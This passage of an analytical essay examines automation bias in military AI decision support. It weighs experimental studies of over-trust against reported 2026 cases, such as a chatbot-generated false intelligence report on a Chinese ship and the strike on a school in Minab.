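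Shaw and Nave tested a deadline in their second experiment. Of 485 participants, 228 had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had no time limit. Everyone could consult the chatbot on all but one puzzle.

| | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers on the puzzle without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Correct answers with the chatbot available | 51.9% | 38.9% |
| Followed right advice after consulting it | 80.3% | 67.4% |
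| Followed wrong advice after consulting it | 74.6% | 72.3% |

The deadline made people worse at the puzzles, but it didn't make them more likely to consult the chatbot or to follow its wrong answers. They followed less of its correct advice, though the difference between the deadline's effects on following correct and wrong advice was not statistically significant.

Press accounts give a different impression. In a Stanford Daily opinion piece, *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI*, Gupta (2026) writes that the odds of giving in to a wrong answer rather than overriding it were about three times as high with a 30-second limit. The figure comes from a pooled analysis of all the experiments. It compares people who followed wrong advice with people who rejected it and solved the puzzle, so it leaves out those who rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong.

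With a deadline, about 80 percent of people who received wrong advice followed it, 6 percent corrected it, and 14 percent rejected it but gave another wrong answer or none. The share who followed it was only about four percentage points higher than without a deadline, while the share who corrected it was about 12 points lower. Most of the tripling therefore comes from people who doubted the machine but didn't have time to work out a better answer. The estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.03, which is almost no effect, to 9.88.

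When experts accept wrong machine advice, time pressure may make their errors larger without making them more frequent. In a 2025 study by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues describe, 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples. In 38 of 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7 percent, they replaced a correct judgment with the system's wrong one. Time pressure didn't change how often this happened, but it made the errors larger. If this also holds for military staffs, it matters most for estimates such as the number of civilians in a building, where an error of twenty should change a decision that an error of two might not.

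The evidence from military participants is limited. Salatino and colleagues gave cadets and officers 4 or 15 seconds to decide on a drone attack. The participants attacked in 96 percent of the cases where an attack was clearly justified, 2 percent of those where it was clearly wrong, and 60 percent of those that set a military advantage against possible harm to civilians or infrastructure. The researchers report no effect of either the deadline or the AI advice on these rates, but a sample of 36 could easily miss a moderate effect. Participants felt slightly less responsible with the shorter deadline (71, down from 73). The researchers connect this drop with over-reliance, but they don't report how often participants accepted wrong advice.

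These tasks leave out most of what a commander does. Participants had only the evidence that the researchers gave them, and many had no professional reason to care about the answers, though the pathologists and the Belgian cadets and officers did. A commander can consult her staff, ask for another drone pass or wait. In a headquarters, time pressure may cause most of its harm by preventing these steps, an effect that none of these experiments measured. The experiments also left out fear, lack of sleep and months of experience with the same tool. It is unclear whether officers would accept wrong advice more or less often than the participants did. Training and professional pride could make them more careful than students, but they would also trust a military system that is right 95 percent of the time much more than a chatbot that is wrong half the time. An experiment at West Point has examined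 whether technical knowledge protects people from accepting wrong advice.

### Deadlines from events and deadlines from headquarters

Amoroso and colleagues distinguish time pressure that is inherent in a situation from pressure that a military force creates. Nuclear early warning is the clearest example of inherent pressure, because a missile usually takes less than 30 minutes to arrive. Supporters of AI in early warning expect faster detection to give leaders more time to think. Amoroso and colleagues reply that leaders would need some of that time to check the software, since even a very accurate system can occasionally raise a false alarm, and one false alarm could start a nuclear war. For example, if AI shortens detection by three minutes but officers need five more minutes to confirm an unexplained alert, leaders have two minutes less to decide. However, officers have to check warnings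 from older systems too, so only the extra time needed to check AI counts against it.

The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov faced this kind of deadline in September 1983, when a satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real American attack would have begun with far more than five missiles. Because he already had an idea of what a real attack would look like, he could test the warning against it without collecting much new evidence. His reasoning would have failed if the United States had chosen to start with a small strike.

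Other crews have had doubts about a machine and followed it anyway. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues write that the operators followed the system's threat classification even though they had seen that some of its displays were wrong. A crew that believes a missile is heading towards it has very little time to check whether the system is right.

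A force creates its own time pressure when it sets a pace that the situation doesn't require. Amoroso and colleagues use Israeli targeting in Gaza as their example, relying on press reports in which anonymous sources said their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. The American strikes on Iran in 2026 raise the question of whether their pace was also self-imposed. A single decision can involve both self-imposed pressure and pressure from the situation. The commander with the eleven trucks has ten minutes because the trucks will then enter a town. If her headquarters demanded an answer in two minutes to keep up its daily number of strikes, it would take away the other eight.

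A headquarters can restore those eight minutes with an order, but it can only prepare for deadlines it didn't choose. Choosing speed isn't always a mistake, because a slower force may let a launcher escape and fire again. But the choice affects who is to blame for errors. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if analysts had no reasonable chance to verify a target, their wrong approvals are examples of wrongful use of the system, not automation bias. On that view, training the analysts to be more sceptical would do little good, because the fault lies with whoever set the pace.

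### What is wrong with trusting a better system?

If a system is right more often than the officer who uses it, it may seem odd to call her biased for following it. Suppose that it correctly answers 95 percent of yes-or-no questions, that she correctly answers 85 percent, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the system is right is

(0.95 × 0.15) / (0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85) ≈ 0.77

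An officer who always trusts herself over the software when they disagree will therefore be wrong about three times out of four. But 77 percent is an average over all disagreements. If she knows that the barracks on the target list became a clinic last month and that the software's records predate the change, the average is little help in judging this building.

Jovchevski and colleagues divide automation bias into two forms. In the weak form, a person doesn't look at available evidence that contradicts the system. They regard this as negligence, at least when the stakes are high and she had a fair chance to look. In the strong form, she sees the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. They argue that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's performance warrants, even when a person's low confidence in her own judgment seems to make deferring rational. Their example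 is a loan officer who knows that a credit-scoring system has data on too few people with irregular incomes, but still accepts its assessment of such a person because it has usually been right.

In another cited experiment, people decided whether to cooperate with a partner they had judged very likely to let them down. Without advice, 6 percent cooperated, but 44 percent did when an AI recommended it. Advice from a human expert had no significant effect. This is good evidence that the label "AI" is persuasive in itself, but it doesn't prove that following the advice was irrational.

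Jovchevski and colleagues raise a further objection that doesn't depend on accuracy alone. They argue that armed forces keep a person in the decision so that someone will weigh the reasons for and against each particular act and answer for it to the people it affects. The fact that a system is usually right is a reason to believe it, but doesn't explain why evidence that a particular building was a clinic was not enough to stop a strike on it. An officer may still follow the recommendation, but only after weighing that evidence herself.

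People near a target have a strong interest in whichever procedure kills the fewest civilians by mistake. If that procedure is deferring to the software, a duty to exercise human judgment would get some of them killed. Jovchevski and colleagues partly accept this objection. They agree that deference can be rational when a system is reliably and significantly better than people at a task that people can't check in a reasonable time, and that human intervention might then even be undesirable. But they don't accept that a good record is enough by itself when there is contrary evidence and lives are at stake.

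The experiments can show whether deferring to the machine improves accuracy on a particular task. The luggage screeners would mostly have done better by deferring more. The pathologists changed their estimates to match the AI's 67 times, which improved the result 29 times and worsened it 38 times, so they would have done slightly better by keeping their own. The commander with the eleven trucks doesn't know whether deferring would make her more accurate, because her page shows "high confidence" but no error rate for identifying moving vehicles at night.

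## Does technical knowledge protect officers from over-trust?

The commander might have asked for that error rate if she had known more about AI. In the most relevant experiment so far, West Point cadets, who learn about AI as part of their education, followed wrong advice from an AI less than half as often as civilians of similar age. But the experiment doesn't show that knowing about AI was the reason, and there is much less evidence on officers old enough to command a division.

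### The risk of knowing a little

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people's background in AI affects how much they rely on it. They surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country or to an adversary. After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, they judged ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds an adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could keep their answer or change it. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether it was right.

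Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's AI background from 0 to 1, combining two quiz questions, exposure to AI in the news or at work, programming experience, and use of everyday AI products. The results fit their expectation of a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. In their statistical model, people with the least background changed their answer after 20 percent of the AI's opinions, compared with 25 percent for those in the middle of the scale and 16 percent for those at the top. They interpret this as slight algorithm aversion among those with the least background, automation bias among those with a little, and more balanced reliance among those with the most.

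The curve counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right, so a lower point isn't necessarily better. A more useful measure is the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than created one. Among people who got fewer than three of the five practice rounds right, that share rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased. Their background seems to have helped them tell good advice from bad.

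The fall at the top of the curve is its least certain part. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both quiz questions correctly, and the average background score was 0.23. The 16 percent figure also appears to be an extrapolation, because the published coefficients give that value for a score of 1, but the highest score in the sample was 0.86. At 0.86, they give about 19 percent, almost the same as for people with no background.

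In the same model, reliance peaks at a score of about 0.42, above the scores of at least three quarters of the participants. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, near the average participant's score. If the rising part of the curve is causal, a brief introduction to AI could make a complete beginner rely on it more.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

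Their analysis of errors covers only the five easier rounds. In those rounds, participants could see enough of the aircraft's wings and tail to work out the answer from a guide, and so to check the advice. In the harder rounds, the researchers completely hid one of the three identifying features, so nobody could verify what the adviser said. These are the results for AI advice:

| | Civilians | Cadets |
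|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| The same error, adjusted estimate | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Rejected correct advice, by the researchers' count | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The raw and adjusted rates for wrong advice differ mainly because they have different denominators. The raw rates are the errors divided by all the rounds in the first row, including the roughly half in which the AI was right and there was no wrong advice to follow. The adjusted estimates come from a regression on 870 rounds in which the AI was wrong. If the AI was wrong in exactly half of the first-row rounds, the cadets made 20 errors in 258 chances, or 7.8 percent, and the civilians made 143 in 796, or 18.0 percent. Those figures are close to the adjusted ones, so adjusting for age, sex and other differences changed little.

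A cadet who received wrong advice therefore switched to it about one time in twelve. This estimate is based on only 20 errors, and its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent. It also excludes rounds in which the AI confirmed a cadet's existing mistake, because the researchers counted advice as followed only if the cadet changed an answer to match it.

That rule makes the figures for rejecting correct advice much less informative. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and the researchers counted 229 of those, nearly 90 percent, as rejections. But a cadet whose first answer was already correct had no reason to change it. Most of the 229 must be rounds of this kind, since otherwise the cadets' first answers would have been wrong in almost nine rounds out of ten.

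Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't distinguish cadets' distrust of the AI from confidence in their own first answers. They still suggest that whatever protects cadets from bad advice doesn't make them more willing to accept good advice. Their counts don't support a conclusion either way. To settle this, they would need to report how often cadets who started out wrong accepted a correction.

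### Is knowledge of AI the reason?

In the same regression, being a West Point cadet reduced the odds of following wrong advice by about 60 percent, a statistically significant effect (coefficient −0.937; e^−0.937 ≈ 0.39). The coefficient for AI background was 0.069 with a standard error of 0.116, so the study found no sign that people with more AI background made the error less often. If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, it should also have protected the better-informed civilians.

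This result doesn't refute the earlier curve, because the regression tests only for a straight-line effect of AI background, and a relationship that rises and then falls can show up as no effect. The background score is also a poor measure of what a commander needs to know. People answer two quiz questions: in one they identify true statements about AI, such as that machine learning is a type of AI, and in the other they name its main types. They also gain points for having used film recommendations and recognising them as AI. An officer could score well without knowing that a classifier may fail in unfamiliar terrain or that three reports can come from one source.

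Other differences between the groups, such as skill at the task, could explain the cadets' advantage. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 percent, about what guessing would give. People who know they are guessing have good reason to listen to an adviser. The cadets' advantage remains when the regression controls for practice scores, which counts against this explanation, but five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Skill did matter in the larger survey, where people who got no practice rounds right changed their answer after more than 25 percent of the AI's opinions, compared with 18 percent for those with a perfect score.

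The regression also doesn't adjust for country, although the civilians came from nine countries and the cadets from an American academy. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, when chatbots had made AI's mistakes much more familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft requires no knowledge of technology, and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little since 2022. The first point is true of identifying aircraft, but the study is about how people treat the advice. Finally, the course director invited 529 cadets to take the survey for a small amount of course credit, and only 236 completed it. The more conscientious cadets may have been more likely to take part.

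The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) overstates the result, because Kahn and colleagues didn't test cadets before and after a course or compare cadets who had taken one with cadets who hadn't. Horowitz was more careful, telling Defense One that the study suggests training could be effective and that the cadets' own training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

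The cadets seem to have used judgment rather than merely sticking to their first answers. They changed their answer in 8.5 percent of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing. The civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 percent). Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference to either group.

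In this experiment, the adviser described as "tested" was wrong as often as the other, because the researchers set the accuracy of the advice at random. It is sensible to ask whether a system has been tested, but an officer who has learned to trust tested systems still depends on whoever describes the testing. In the case of the eleven trucks, "tested" could mean tested only in daylight on parked vehicles.

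Over-trust was also easier to avoid in the experiment than it is in a headquarters, because participants always gave their own answer before they heard the advice, whereas the commander read the software's conclusion first. The experiment could also measure only errors of commission. Participants couldn't revise their answers when they received no advice, so the study can't show whether cadets keep looking when the software gives none.

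### Officers who reject the machine

Rejecting a machine's finding can also kill people. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS *Vincennes*, the American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgment instead.

The largest study to report such distrust among military personnel is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), the Israeli targeting experiment described earlier, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Shereshevsky, who co-wrote it, explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, and that more detailed information closed the gap. He reports no evidence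 of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The preference for human analysts isn't necessarily a mistake, since a difference in approval rates doesn't show which source was better. The difference doesn't rule out automation bias either, because people could prefer human intelligence and still accept AI findings more often than they should. The benefit of the extra detail is also uncertain, because if it makes officers trust a system as much as a human analyst, it may do so even when the system is wrong. In the comments on Schneier on Security, a reader of the study lists technological literacy among the factors linked to how confident participants felt in their decisions. Greater confidence would not always help, since people can be confident and wrong.

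An Australian experiment found neither over-trust nor aversion. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers 12 short films in which a stranger approached or passed friendly soldiers, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a camera or phone. The trainees had to decide whether to shoot. Some films carried labels that imitated the output of object-recognition software, and some of those labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the wrong labels detectably changed the trainees' decisions, though with so few participants the experiment could have missed a small effect.

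Dobos and colleagues think the trainees gave the labels little weight because they were confident in what they saw. This may also help explain the results from West Point, where the cadets could check the advice against the picture. Both studies suggest that future officers often resist a wrong label when they can see the evidence. A division commander, however, usually works from a written summary that may already contain the error.

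### What senior officers say they trust

Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College has studied officers much closer to that commander in age and rank. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), he surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and the US military draws its generals and admirals from this group.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which people rate descriptions whose features vary at random, so the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. Each officer rated nine versions of a new AI technology that US Army forces use in a large war against an equal opponent. The versions differed in nine ways, including the technology's precision, how much control humans kept, how many civilians died and who regulated it. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which Lushenko converted to a range from 0 to 1.

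Civilian deaths had the largest effect. Trust was 0.31 lower when the technology killed the highest number of civilians in the study than when it killed two or fewer. Trust was 0.11 higher with maximum precision than with moderate precision, and 0.09 higher with international regulation than with none. Trust was 0.09 lower when the technology was fully autonomous than when it shared control with a human. Officers also trusted AI somewhat more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, which is worrying if they therefore check intelligence products less carefully. The commander's page is an intelligence product that she will use to decide on a strike.

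In principle, this trust is calibrated, because it rises with accuracy. But Lushenko told the officers how precise each technology was, how many people it killed and how much it contributed to the mission. A commander often doesn't know how precise a system is when she has to decide, and she can't yet know how many people it will kill or how much it will contribute. The study shows how senior officers would judge a system with a known record, which is a different skill from judging one finding from a system whose record they haven't seen. Lushenko also notes that a survey doesn't reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis.

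Some of the officers' comments suggest aversion to AI. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." Taken literally, this rules out fully trusting even a system that outperformed every alternative, although the same officer accepted that AI would be a large part of the future. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, concluded that service members overall question the merits of teaming up with machines. Yet most of the average ratings in his later article fall between about 0.6 and 0.7, somewhat above the neutral point of 0.5, so the typical officer in that study was mildly trusting.

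Stated distrust may not change what officers do. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, calls it a serious problem that officers can approve systems they don't trust. An officer might do this because her superiors have already adopted the system, or because she has no alternative. In either case, her doubts would help only if they led her to check the system's output.

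### Rank, age and growing up with AI

The evidence on senior officers is mostly about attitudes, while the clearest evidence on errors comes from people in their early twenties. Kahn and colleagues list mid-career and late-career officers, non-commissioned officers and other branches of the military among the groups that still need a similar experiment. Lushenko found only limited differences between ranks, but he deliberately concentrated on field-grade officers, who in the Army are majors and colonels, so his results can't show whether a colonel differs from a lieutenant. He cites a study in which senior British officers weighed much the same factors as his American ones. He writes at the Modern War Institute that earlier surveys of Australian and Korean soldiers are more descriptive than experimental.

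Seniority could reduce or increase over-trust. A colonel who has watched many convoys may notice that trucks an AI has identified as rocket artillery don't move like it, even if she knows nothing about AI. But senior officers depend on their staffs to examine the evidence, so they have fewer chances to use that experience.

The survey data give little reason to expect over-trust to fade as today's cadets, whom Kahn and colleagues call "AI natives", rise through the ranks. The 702 civilians were 22 on average, so they had grown up with much of the same technology as the cadets. They changed their answers after 23 percent of all advice, human or AI, the same rate as the full sample of 9,000, whose average age was 46. Their AI background scores were also similar, at 0.25 against 0.23, though the formulas differed slightly. However, they took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a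 chatbot, and later groups of young people may behave differently.

Familiarity with AI may even increase reliance on it. Horowitz and Kahn also analysed the parts of their background score separately. Reliance rose most steeply with familiarity, which covers how much people had heard, read or studied about AI. The least familiar people had a 19 percent chance of changing an answer on the AI's advice. That chance rose to a peak of 29 percent as familiarity increased, then fell to 22 percent for the most familiar, still slightly above the least familiar. With knowledge, as measured by a quiz, the chance rose from 22 to 25 percent and then fell to 16. The most knowledgeable people therefore relied on AI least, but the evidence for this is weak because so few people did well on the quiz.

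The cadets' average knowledge score was about twice that of the civilians, but even at an academy that teaches AI to everyone, only 33 of the 236 cadets answered both quiz questions correctly. The cadets were also more enthusiastic about AI than the civilians and more doubtful of its accuracy. Civilians who agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while among the cadets those who disagreed were ahead by 7 points.

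Lushenko cites research that people born between 1997 and 2007 are sceptical of AI, and that users who start with high trust tend to lose some of it as they see errors. Both tendencies would reduce over-trust. But an officer who is only generally sceptical would doubt the AI's correct findings as well as its wrong ones, and she can't check them all in ten minutes.

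## What happened when AI-assisted intelligence reached commanders in Gaza and Iran?

Unlike the cadets and officers in these experiments, the American commanders who prepared to board a Chinese ship in spring 2026 apparently didn't know that a machine was advising them. A report had warned them that the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, but the warning was false, as Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026). Most public knowledge of the episode comes from people who spoke anonymously, as it does for two deadlier cases, the American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab and the Israeli army's use of a system called Lavender in Gaza.

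### The Chinese ship

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) and *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (Ynet, 2026) relay CNN's account. In that account, US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii supplied intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, and an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other transmissions) and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report and sent it out.

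Armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found the chatbot's mistake and stopped the operation.

CNN cites four people familiar with the episode. Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered its questions, so no official has confirmed the story on the record. Keating notes that CNN's report doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used the chatbot or how officials noticed the error. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, though this may matter little. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China*, a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly copies of the commercial ones "wearing lipstick".

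CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying. One of its sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The source may have seen the facts behind the first claim, but the second is a guess about how China would have reacted to a boarding. A boarding could also have caused a diplomatic crisis without any fighting.

If the account is right, the first two links in the chain failed, because the output was false and the commanders couldn't tell. The format probably made the error harder to notice. Officers trust a standard intelligence report because analysts have normally assessed its sources, and the AI reproduced the layout without that procedure. The mixture of public and secret material may have made the finding look stronger still, since a reader could have thought two kinds of evidence agreed when a chatbot had connected them.

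The third link held because somebody had time to check and did. A cargo ship at 15 knots covers less than 30 kilometres in an hour, so a navy can usually follow one while its staff checks the original documents. The commanders could probably have made the same check before they launched any aircraft.

There is a little evidence on the fourth link, habit. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that, according to CNN's sources, comparable errors had happened before and the armed forces have no common standard for catching them. These sources could know only about errors that somebody had noticed.

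Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. The term fits if the analyst had a readable manifest on the screen and didn't look at it, but no published account includes that detail. Keating also quotes Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford University's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, who says that bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. In her view, AI makes it much easier for them to be confident while seeing less of where the data came from.

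Technical knowledge would have helped the analyst most. An analyst who knew that a language model can produce a made-up identification and then arguments to support it would have had a reason to check the answer against the manifest. The same knowledge would have helped a commander only if she knew that a chatbot was involved, and the officials seem to have learned this only when they examined the report. Without understanding AI, she could still have asked which document or witness identified the cargo, a question intelligence officers have always had to answer.

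### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that they struck at about 10:45 a.m., when children were in class. The school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces, on land that had once belonged to the base.

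Counts of the dead differ. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, reports at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Drop Site News, which interviewed teachers, parents and first responders, counts at least 156 dead, including 120 children and 26 teachers, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Iranian sources give higher figures. The authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died (Human Rights Watch, 2026), and state media reported the deaths of 168 children and 14 teachers.

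The evidence that the United States carried out the strike is strong. Just Security describes video of an American-made Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base on the same day, and missile fragments consistent with a Tomahawk. No other country in the conflict is known to operate these missiles. NPR has confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible. The US government hasn't publicly accepted this finding. As of June, according to Airwars, it had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base.

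Anyone with access to commercial satellite pictures could have seen that the site had changed. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base by 2017. A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reports that the school also had a website and had been visible online for years.

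According to unnamed officials, an American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and noted them in a digital tool, but the school stayed on record as a military facility. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report, adds that this tool was not connected to the official database from which the military develops targets. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry.

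NDTV relays a New York Times report that targeting officials used seven-year-old satellite imagery that didn't show the school. This is difficult to reconcile with the other evidence, because imagery of that age would date from about 2019, after the commercial picture of the football pitch. The reported age may be approximate, or the military's picture may have been too coarse to show the school. Someone may also have mistaken a school in the picture for the naval facility named in the database, which would be a case of the anchoring described earlier.

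Several news organisations agree that the strike was based on an outdated classification, but they may agree partly because the same officials spoke to more than one reporter. Bloomberg spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, which reduces this worry. The satellite pictures are better confirmation because they don't depend on any official's account.

Commanders may have had a warning before the Minab school strike. A CNN report carried by Egypt Independent says senior commanders bypassed warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of the sources said the commanders did this for "expediency" as they rushed to provide targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that the alerts were built into the Pentagon's software for developing targets.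 Nobody has claimed that any of the warnings identified the site as a school.

The military also had fewer people whose job was to notice such things. Bloomberg's sources said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm staff by about 90 percent, and that the team at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had shrunk from ten people to one. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site, and the rules didn't require it.

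A separate check, target vetting, tests whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. It is optional, and The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether Central Command used it. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable for a commander. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led the Pentagon's original Project Maven, said a command that failed to verify its intelligence would have no excuse.

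### Did Maven choose the school?

Accounts differ on the software's role. According to Bloomberg's sources, the military entered the site into Maven under its old classification, along with other potential targets, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The sources also said some Central Command personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for supplying sound data or spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

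Other sources blame people for the Iran school strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the bombing campaign. According to Military Times' summary, they blame stale data that humans had compiled and fed to Maven. *Probe finds US fault in deadly Iran school strike*, from Torre News, relays a New York Times report of preliminary findings that new AI tools were "unlikely" to be the main reason nobody rechecked the old information.

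Reports also disagree about the role of Claude, the language model used with Maven. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude doesn't directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "choose", which can refer to three separate decisions. The first was to classify the site as military, which people did years ago, before the school existed as a separate site. The second was to put it on the list for the first day, and Bloomberg's sources say Maven was involved in this step. The third was to approve the strike. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that humans make the final decisions on what to strike, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes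 that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school.

It is therefore still unclear how much Maven's recommendation mattered. Sites linked to the IRGC's navy were a high priority before the war, and a planner working without Maven might well have picked a building labelled as one of them. If so, Maven sped up a choice that people would have made anyway.

The staff's reported belief that Maven was checking the intelligence seems more important. If officers believed that the software would flag an outdated record, they would have taken no flag as a sign that the record was sound. This error of omission can happen even if the software does everything its maker promised. Over-reliance on AI could therefore have contributed to the strike without being the main cause.

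The first link clearly failed, since the target record was wrong. Whether the second failed is disputed. If CNN's sources are right, senior commanders could tell the intelligence was old but approved the strikes anyway. Officers further down the chain of command may have had no such warning, or may have assumed the software had dealt with the problem.

The deadline came from Washington. Bloomberg's sources said the urgency of the order to attack reduced the time for finalising targets. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel to the Pentagon's general counsel, told Bloomberg that a rush to hit pre-planned targets "just isn't the same thing" as a rush to respond to an attack. The difference also matters in law. Human Rights Watch explains that an attacking force must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. UN investigators concluded that the United States had failed in this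 duty and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime.

On the fourth link, the staff's expectations of Maven suggest that some of them already relied on it routinely. The evidence is thin because the officials gave no numbers and didn't explain how those expectations had developed.

The staff who expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence needed to know that a system can combine more than 150 data inputs without checking whether any of them is true. The senior commanders in CNN's account had less need for technical knowledge, because a person can understand a warning that intelligence is years old without knowing anything about software.

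A general distrust of AI would not have saved the school either, because the wrong entry would have misled staff working by hand. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that more automation could help, such as software that compares each target with public services like Google Maps and sends anything odd to a person. Palantir has reportedly since changed Maven to recheck the intelligence behind a target.

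The final investigation report could settle several of these disputes, but the Pentagon hasn't published it. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* (Bloomberg, in The Straits Times, mid-October 2026) reports that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the midterm elections at the earliest. Officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, while the Pentagon said it was still under way. A defence bill in the House would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a committee within 30 days of completion, but the 30 days wouldn't start while the Pentagon describes the work as unfinished.

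### How long did each target get?

According to NDTV, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the average time available for each of 1,000 targets, if *n* officers divide the approvals among themselves and work without a break, is

86,400 × *n* / 1,000 = 86.4 × *n* seconds

A single approver would have 86 seconds per target, while ten approvers sharing the work would have about 14 minutes per target. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that analysts worry people have less and less time to review targets that AI helps to find, and the 86-second figure seems to confirm this.

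But the calculation assumes that officers reviewed the targets on the day the missiles flew, which is unlikely for the opening of a planned war. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds more in the weeks before the attack. If ten officers had reviewed 1,000 targets over two weeks, at eight hours a day, they would have had 67 minutes for each. If the late order had compressed the work into three twelve-hour days, they would have had about 22 minutes. Both schedules are hypothetical, and nobody outside the military knows which is closer to the truth or how many approvers there were.

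Officers may also have made fewer decisions than there were targets. Satellite pictures of the Minab compound show signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. An officer might have reviewed the whole compound once, while the military might have counted each building as a separate target.

Targets that US forces found after the fighting began would be a better test, since nobody could have vetted those in advance. The Decoder relays a Wall Street Journal count of more than 3,000 targets in the first days of the war but doesn't separate those found before the fighting from those found after it began. An average review time would also hide the hardest cases, because a staff can approve an isolated radar station in a minute and spend the time saved on a building in a town.

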